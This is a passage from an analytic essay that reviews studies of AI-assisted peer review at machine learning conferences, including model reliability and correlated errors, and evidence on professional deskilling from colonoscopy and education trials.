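To test whether AI-assisted reviews affected acceptance decisions, the study matched papers in pairs. For example, it paired a paper that had human scores of 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had three human reviews, two of which also gave 5 and 6. The third score could be anything. Across about 2,600 pairs, papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the advantage was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

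Russo Latona and colleagues present these as causal effects, but the reviewers chose whether to use AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A reviewer with little time may use a chatbot and also give a safe 6, because a rejection takes more work to defend. That reviewer would have been generous without the chatbot. The acceptance result has the same weakness, and the matching may also have missed differences between papers that abstracts and scores do not capture. The detector also cannot distinguish reviewers who asked AI for a verdict from those who asked it to improve their English.

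*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), the larger study, uses more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML to test whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. At first they appeared to. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviewers scored papers written without detectable AI help 0.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

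Most of this apparent favouritism came from differences in the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous to weak papers but hardly more generous to good ones, and AI-assisted papers were much more common among the weak. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.1, which could easily be chance. AI-assisted reviews were still more generous overall, by 0.24 points for papers without AI help and 0.34 for papers with it. Like the gap at ICLR 2024, this may partly reflect which reviewers choose to use AI. The detector may also contribute, because it counts words typical of models. If those words are more common in praise than in criticism, it will flag favourable reviews more often, whoever wrote them.

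Sharma and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to review ICLR 2025 papers on its own. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Its scores averaged 1.6 points higher than human reviewers' scores for papers without AI help and 2.2 points higher for AI-assisted papers. Real AI-assisted reviews showed only about 15% of that inflation in both cases, so most reviewers who used AI cannot simply have copied scores like these.

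The 15% is an average over people who used AI in unknown ways, so it can't be treated as a weight of advice and compared with the much higher 45% in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. One in seven might have adopted the model's verdict outright while the other six only used AI to polish their prose. For a conference, that would be much worse than every reviewer shifting their verdict a little, because some papers would in effect get an AI review under a human name.

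The gaps in scores do not contradict the ICML trial. Converted to ICML's six-point scale, 0.14 and 0.24 points become roughly 0.08 and 0.14, well within the half point in either direction that the trial can't rule out. The acceptance result is harder to reconcile with the trial. By Pangram's estimates, the permissive policy added about 0.8 AI-assisted reviews per paper compared with papers moved to the ban. If each such review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, the acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy. It was half a point lower, with a 95% interval of about −2.7 to +1.7 calculated from the published counts. The 3.1-point estimate is also uncertain, with an interval of about 0.4 to 5.8, so a small real effect would be consistent with both studies. It seems likely that the estimate was too high, or at least that it doesn't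 apply to a conference that limits what reviewers may ask a model to do.

AI may also change what reviewers write about without changing their scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, used software to label each sentence of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by the quality it assessed. AI-assisted reviews contained more summary and less discussion of originality. The same doubts about who uses AI apply here, but a chair choosing between two borderline papers would probably want the discussion of originality.

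### Area chairs

A reviewer's generosity matters only if the area chair acts on it. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviews agreed with the final decision 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ones 73.8%. They concluded that human reviews carry more influence. Baumann and colleagues found a larger gap for AI-generated reviews in 8,015 papers that each had at least one AI-generated review and at least one human review. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time and AI scores about 71%. Area chairs may be discounting reviews that look generated, but the gap could equally arise without any discounting if human reviewers and area chairs notice the same strengths and flaws.

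In the ICML survey, 75 of 160 area chairs said they had used AI themselves, most often to edit their prose or to combine the reviewers' opinions. Sharma and colleagues detected substantial AI involvement in up to 49% of area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025. Papers with an AI-assisted summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers in the same field with similar review scores. For a paper that otherwise had an even chance, this would mean a chance of about 55%.

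However, area chairs do not seem to have let the models make the decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked for a decision, it accepted only 44, while the real area chairs had accepted 107. Area chairs who copied such a model would have accepted fewer papers than their colleagues, so the association with acceptance probably has some other source. An area chair may be more willing to let a model write the summary for an acceptance, which nobody is likely to dispute, than for a rejection. The scores also omit much of what an area chair knows, such as how well the authors answered a criticism.

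### Suggestions after the review

In the ICLR 2025 study by Thakkar and colleagues, a model commented only on finished reviews. It made suggestions on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 5,031 of them (27%).

The suggestions mostly concerned clarity and tone. Chen and colleagues reproduce an email to a reviewer who had written that a paper seemed too narrow for ICLR and had complained about missing prior studies. The model suggested explaining which parts of the work did not fit the conference and which missing studies mattered most for comparison. Neither suggestion included a judgement of the paper's quality. The study therefore shows that many reviewers will accept help in expressing a judgement, but it provides little evidence about whether they would let a model replace that judgement.

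Chen and colleagues then surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received this feedback. They report that reviewers found the comments relevant but doubted their substance. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to evaluate the paper.

This selectiveness is encouraging, since reviewers with automation bias would presumably have accepted more. But it does not show that they relied on the AI appropriately, because a rate of 27% is excellent if about a quarter of the suggestions were worth following and poor if nearly all of them were. The accepted advice was probably useful on the whole, since assessors found the revised reviews more informative, but the advice that reviewers did not take would need to be assessed too. Some reviewers may have considered it and disagreed, while others may never have opened the email. Reviewers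 who resist any challenge to their authority could also be showing algorithm aversion, especially if the challenge is correct.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned some reviewers or area chairs to see an AI review before judging a paper and others to judge without one. The AAAI pilot described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) came close, but every fully reviewed paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

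NeurIPS designed a more informative experiment for its 2026 conference. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work unaided, use a language model freely or use the model with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how they were produced. The system records the reviewer's full conversation with the model, so researchers may be able to trace a change of mind to a particular piece of advice. No results appear to be public yet. The volunteers will know that the conference is logging their conversations, which may make them more careful than reviewers who use a chatbot privately.

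The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes another study, about a large conference on language processing. The study compares how useful and accurate AI reviews are, not whether they influence anyone.

The evidence on area chairs is also indirect. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised AI reviewers' scores by rewording papers' abstracts. They warn that inflated reviews could bias area chairs and turn some rejections into acceptances. This is plausible, particularly because the rewording often made a model's repeated ratings more consistent, and an area chair might trust consistent scores more. But no area chairs took part in the experiments, and Wang and colleagues caution that such score changes alone do not show an effect on a conference's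 decisions.

A direct test would follow the design of the medical experiments. Reviewers would give a paper a provisional score, see a favourable AI review, an unfavourable one or none, and then score the paper again. Some papers would need known flaws, so that the researchers could tell whether a changed score was a correction or a mistake. Misleading reviewers about live submissions would be unfair to the authors, but papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected would work nearly as well.

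ICLR's 2027 rules may produce some of the same data as a by-product, because reviewers who write with AI must submit their original assessments and chatbot exchanges. Those records will probably understate how much AI changes reviewers' opinions in private, since the rule against substantial mismatches gives reviewers a strong reason to keep their first opinion even when the model has found a real flaw.

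## How good are the AI judgements that reviewers might rely on?

A reviewer who defers to a better judge is over-relying on it only if the reviewer would have caught flaws that the judge misses. Suppose a chatbot finds 70% of the serious flaws in a set of papers, and a reviewer working alone finds 50%. A reviewer who adopts the chatbot's list and stops looking now catches 70%, up from 50%. But if the two miss flaws independently, a reviewer who read the papers and also consulted the chatbot would catch 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). The reviewer who stops looking therefore misses 15% of the flaws that could have been caught by doing both. If the chatbot already finds every flaw the reviewer would, the review loses nothing when the reviewer defers to it.

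The harm therefore depends on which mistakes AI reviewers make, as well as how many. As of late 2026, experts often rate criticism from good models above that of human reviewers, and these models also find many planted errors. The scores they give papers are much less dependable than their criticism, and models from different companies tend to be wrong about the same papers.

### Reviews that people preferred

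King and Worthington report the strongest result in AI's favour. They compared AI with human reviewing under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

The study covered 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the guidelines given to the human reviewers, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which, and former journal editors judged a sample of pairs. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources and about a third as many incorrect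 claims per review as the human reviews.

However, rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors revise, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The result therefore concerns advice to authors, and is little help in deciding whether a conference reviewer should trust an AI's recommendation to accept or reject. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

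Biswas and colleagues gathered opinions on a much larger scale in AAAI's pilot, collecting 5,834 survey responses about the official AI reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors and raising points they had not considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors.

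Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 specialist scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as that human reviewer. The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

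Part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from a rule that limited each AI review to five criticisms. Human reviews had no such limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms, so they probably included more small points that lowered their scores. In comparisons of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page on the project, so the best human reviewer was still better on slightly more than half. All 82 papers had also passed peer review, so the study could not test whether AI recognises a paper that should not be published.

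### Who should judge a review?

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects to the choice of judges in many of these comparisons. If AI models assess papers in similar ways, a model will tend to rate another model's review highly. Former editors are not much better judges, because they did not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would.

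King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection. They chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 favoured the AI reviews only for their style, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. These checks deal with style better than with shared blind spots, because GPT-5.5 will not penalise Claude's review for omitting a flaw that both models miss.

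Heng Li's objection applies less to the 45-expert study, because its judges were human specialists in each paper's subfield. But the AI criticisms had a distinctive format, with a claim followed by quotations and comments, so the experts could probably tell which criticisms came from AI. The format may also have helped the AI reviewers score well on evidence.

Authors have also judged AI reviews, with mixed results. Heng Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In the AAAI survey, authors preferred AI on more criteria, but they named poor big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity as its main weaknesses. Unlike journal authors, they did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point. Someone who can use the best three of 30 suggestions and ignore the rest will think more highly of them than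 someone who has to rebut the other 27. Heng Li concedes that authors have their own bias, since they may prefer whichever review creates less work for them.

Comparisons at individual journals also disagree. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each review, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The safest reading is that AI feedback is now often as useful as a good human reviewer's, at least to authors who are free to ignore it.

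### Finding errors

Planted errors allow a more objective test, because the researchers know what a reviewer should find. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited nearly 150 papers to break the logic connecting results to claims. In the flood paper, such an edit might lower the accuracy from 94% to 60% but leave unchanged the conclusion that the network is reliable enough for emergency services. The edits had no significant effect on AI-written reviews. This failure is alarming, but the study dates from August 2025, and reviewers now have access to much stronger models.

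Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested more recent models. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from typos and swapped digits to an abstract that contradicted the body of the paper. Each model reviewed the papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report and again with 978 lines of instructions. The table gives the share of planted errors each model found.

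| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The choice of model changed the result by about 50 percentage points when the prompt was a single sentence, which is probably close to what a hurried reviewer would type. A reviewer who has found one chatbot thorough may therefore be badly misled by another.

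The models were worst at noticing when a paper misrepresented its sources. With the one-sentence prompt, none found more than 29% of these errors in either field. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics, where no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, had the same access to the literature but never used it in the astrophysics runs.

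Most systems were clearly wrong about fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers. The exception was mathematics, where 30% of the reported errors were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. A reviewer who relied on a model's report of a wrong equation in a machine learning paper would have been mistaken more often than not.

These rates are somewhat uncertain because AI models did most of the marking and a human checked the detection results for only one paper. There were also no human reviewers for comparison. Heng Li agrees that spotting errors is a strength of AI, but considers planted errors a poor model of ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

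A flaw in a study's design seems harder to find than a wrong number. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) describes a test on 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Each altered article contained one methodological or statistical flaw specific to its field, similar to the overlapping images in the flood paper. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. They also recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the unaltered articles, although the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Some of these recommendations may have been fair, since leading journals publish flawed papers too. But if a model recommends major revision for every article, its recommendations don't help an editor distinguish sound articles from flawed ones.

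A reviewer can check some claims without relying on a model's judgement. A short program can recompute a percentage, and the reviewer can check a quoted result against the cited paper. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. The reviewer must still check that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem and decide whether the theorem is worth publishing.

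### What is a score worth?

Model scores are fairly repeatable. In a University of Auckland experiment reported in *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), Yang and colleagues generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, running each review ten times. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other models did so for just over 30%.

Voss treats this as a serious failure, but giving a paper the same score ten times in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would score only about 57% of papers identically in all ten runs. Each model's scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers. Random variation is therefore a minor problem, except for authors whose papers score right at a threshold.

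Differences between models are much larger. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Average scores ranged from 3.95, a borderline rejection, to 8.43, close to a clear acceptance. One of the strict models rated 7% of the papers as weak accepts or better, while the most generous rated 99% that highly. If reviewers anchor on these scores, their own scores will shift up or down depending on which chatbot they use.

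An AI's judgement can even depend on the version of the model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave ICLR 2027 submissions to twenty recent models before any decisions had been made, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample on the accept side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% on that side. Human reviewers chose a rating on the accept side in 31% of their reviews. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap between the two versions grew to 79 percentage points.

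The two versions differed much less in which papers they ranked higher. When Guo prompted them to rank each paper against all submissions, their rankings correlated at 0.73 on a second set of 57 papers. So a model's ranking of papers may be informative even when its scores are far too high or too low.

Whether that ranking is as good as a human's depends on the test. In the ICLR 2026 comparison by Baumann and colleagues, human scores identified the accepted paper in a pair more often than AI scores did. The standard measure of this, called AUC, was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores, where guessing would give 0.5.

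This comparison favours the human reviewers. Area chairs read the scores before recommending decisions, so the scores predict those decisions partly because they influenced them. AI-generated reviews were in the same files, but human ones outnumbered them by nearly four to one across the conference, so a paper's human average usually drew on more opinions and carried more weight. The AI reviews also came from whichever models and prompts reviewers had used in late 2025.

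Guo's comparison is fairer because it measures how well a model and a human reviewer each agree with two other human reviewers. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's rankings correlated at 0.44 with the average of the two, while a third human's scores correlated at 0.23. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, against 0.14 for the third human. Each difference could just about be due to chance, but there is no sign that the models were worse. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) likewise finds that individual models agree with human reviewers about as well as other humans do, across 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences.

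Newer models thus seem to rank papers about as well as one more human reviewer would, but this ability may not show in their ordinary scores. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 out of 4 to 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's main sample. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers whose decisions were already known, its scores separated accepted from rejected papers no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.49), while its estimates of each paper's rank reached an AUC of 0.66. Guo plans to test the models against the ICLR 2027 decisions on 16 December 2026.

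### Several reviewers, the same mistake

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper partly because one may notice what another misses. Having several reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated error. If three reviewers overlook the overlapping images in the flood paper for unrelated reasons, a fourth has a good chance of seeing them. But the fourth review adds very little if all four reviewers asked chatbots that didn't mention the images.

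Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were to one another. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content and wording, and compared the directions of pairs of vectors. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. For 60 ICLR papers, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by humans and 0.882 when written by AI agents. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, with a similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.470 for humans. Claude's most common stock phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1%.

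The difference was much smaller in live reviewing. Among all ICLR 2026 reviews, those that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated had a similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers probably used a wider range of models and prompts than the simulation did.

Two reviews can use similar language and make different points. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared the points themselves and found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of humans. The limit of five criticisms may have contributed to this sevenfold difference by pushing every model towards the most obvious problems, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

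A standard formula shows how much correlation between scores reduces the value of extra reviewers. If *n* reviewers give scores with the same variance, and each pair correlates at *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single score. For independent reviewers, it would be 1/*n* times. The number of independent reviewers who would give an equally steady average is therefore:

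effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Baumann and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.49 between AI scores. At that correlation, four AI reviewers are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.49), or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more reviewers soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.49, or about two.

Human reviewers are more independent, but it is unclear by how much. In the 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, Guo found that one reviewer's score had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. This implies a correlation of about 0.15 between any two reviewers, which would make four human reviewers equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. For ICLR 2025, however, Guo cites a correlation of 0.41 between two humans, which would make four reviewers equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The public 2025 scores are final,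 so some reviewers may have moved closer to agreement after reading each other's comments.

The formula also has an important limitation, because it treats all agreement as lost information. Reviewers who picked scores at random would be fully independent, but their scores would be useless. Good reviewers should agree to some extent, since some papers are better than others.

Much of the disagreement between human reviewers seems to be noise. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent roughly 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021), as Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the figure would have been about 75%, so the committees did better than chance but still disagreed often. A presentation at NeurIPS describes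 the two committees' average scores as having little correlation. Low correlation between human reviewers therefore reflects both useful diversity and unreliable individual scores.

Researchers need a standard outside a panel of AI models to tell whether the models agree because they are right or because they make the same errors. Mueller and colleagues used recorded human judgements to assess panels of up to eight models from different families. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The eight models' combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The researchers tried six remedies, including diversifying the models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independence and improved the scores.

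Discussion among the models didn't correct the errors either. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human assessments. The researchers also had nine AI models act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Human judgement is a fallible standard, as the NeurIPS experiments show, and the count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed. But these limitations don't explain why the models differed from human judgement in the same direction.

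Using models from different companies may offer less protection against errors than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg et al., 2025) tested more than 350 models on general question sets and a CV-screening task. On one question set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differed. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a second model to catch.

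*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) used a model to extract and group the claims made in reviews, and concludes that in live peer review, too, reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. It does not establish that AI caused the change. If reviewers' private use of chatbots is responsible, an area chair could mistake the same complaint from three reviewers for corroboration when all three got it from similar models.

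### Importance and novelty

Checking a paper is easier to delegate to AI than judging whether its findings matter. Guo gave the models 24 papers that had won awards at major conferences, and excluded any review in which the model recognised the paper. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of the remaining 20 on the reject side, and GPT-6 Astra 18 of 20. Both ranked the award winners almost the same among all submissions as an ordinary sample of ICLR papers. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the winners slightly higher than the ordinary papers, with medians of 51 and 45 out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with medians of 77 and 58.

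A reviewer who deferred to either GPT model would have had almost no help in recognising papers that human experts thought exceptional, although award committees have their own tastes and a prize does not prove that a paper is important. This result fits the AAAI authors' complaint about weak big-picture judgement.

AI reviews are also weak on specialist knowledge. Kim, Yoon and colleagues identified 16 recurring faults in AI reviews that human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: limited knowledge of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplements, and overstating minor issues. A specialist would probably notice the first fault at once, but a doctoral student reviewing outside their own topic might not, and could easily pass on a demand for an experiment that nobody in the field considers necessary.

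Human reviewers are not very good at predicting importance either. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to predict whether papers will be accepted. On 678 papers from ICLR 2025, the model's predictions and human review scores both had a correlation of only about 0.25 with later citations. Citations partly reflect fashion and authors' fame, so a low correlation does not prove that the reviewers judged badly. But the result gives reviewers little reason to assume that either their own sense of a paper's importance or the model's is better.

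## Do professionals lose skill when AI does part of the work?

Reviewers can catch what a model misses only while they still have the skill to do so. It is easier to study whether regular use of AI weakens such skills in medicine, programming and schools than in peer review, because in those fields researchers can switch the AI off and test people against known answers. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skill is thin. In a Polish study, doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients after AI was introduced, but a later Norwegian study found no such decline. The evidence is stronger for learners, who tend to learn less when AI gives them answers but can learn more when it explains things.

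### What counts as losing a skill?

People often use "deskilling" for problems that need different kinds of evidence. Someone who does worse work with an AI because they follow its mistakes may not have lost any skill, and may do as well as ever without it. Researchers can detect this by comparing similar work done with and without the tool, as in the medical experiments on automation bias.

Loss of an acquired skill shows only when people work without AI, so researchers have to measure their unaided work before and after a period of AI use and compare the change with that of colleagues who continued without it. Without this comparison, the effects of a busier clinic or healthier patients can be mistaken for a loss of skill.

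Some medical educators call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". Researchers can study it only in people who are still learning. The best design is to randomly assign them to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it, ideally after a delay.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes a person's unaided ability before and after a period of AI use as K₀ and K₁:

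change in skill = K₁ − K₀

Fan separates skill loss from the quality of the work people produce with AI, because the two can move in opposite directions. Some of the effort that slows people down during practice, such as recalling a fact or correcting their own mistake, also makes what they learn last longer. A tool that removes this effort can therefore improve people's current work but make their later work worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Fan points out that AI companies' data on millions of conversations show only what people do with AI, not what they can do without it.

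### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage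 points with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients.

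Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the adjustment could only account for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 points). An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the better centres.

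On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection rates in that period would have been lower both with and without AI, and the doctors may have lost little or no skill.

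The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. This is mildly reassuring, but these growths are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this study.

### No lasting decline in Norway

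*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a lab test to identify the growth.

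| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate was significantly different after AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better, as expected by chance.

The study does not clearly refute the Polish one. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and the experience they gained between their first and last phases, about 17 months apart on average, could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Okumura and colleagues likewise found that detection without AI did not decline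 over three years. The title of an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents this as good news, but Pedersen and colleagues note that such a long study has the same problem, because doctors improve with time.

A difference in timing could also make both results correct. The Norwegian doctors' last phase came after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

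This would make sense if the Polish doctors had become less attentive but kept their skill. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill practised for 27 years, especially as the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Missing an adenoma through inattention is just as bad for the patient, but attention should recover much faster than a forgotten skill.

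### Learning with the answers at hand

Experiments with learners can use random assignment, so they provide clearer evidence. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. During maths practice, some pupils could use an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some could use an AI tutor that gave hints instead of full solutions, with the hints designed with teachers, and some had only their notes and textbook. All then took an exam without help.

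Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils who had no AI, but 17% worse in the unaided exam. Many had asked the chatbot for solutions and copied them, and they did not notice that they were learning less. Pupils with the guarded tutor did 127% better in practice than the no-AI group but about the same in the exam, so the guardrails seem to have prevented most of the harm.

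Professionals can have the same problem when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years of experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

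The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the total, although the paper gives it as 17%. AI did not make them significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it. The difference in scores was largest for debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which was probably good practice. Debugging is also the skill people need most when they check code that AI has written.

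Quiz scores varied greatly with how the programmers used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what they remembered later.

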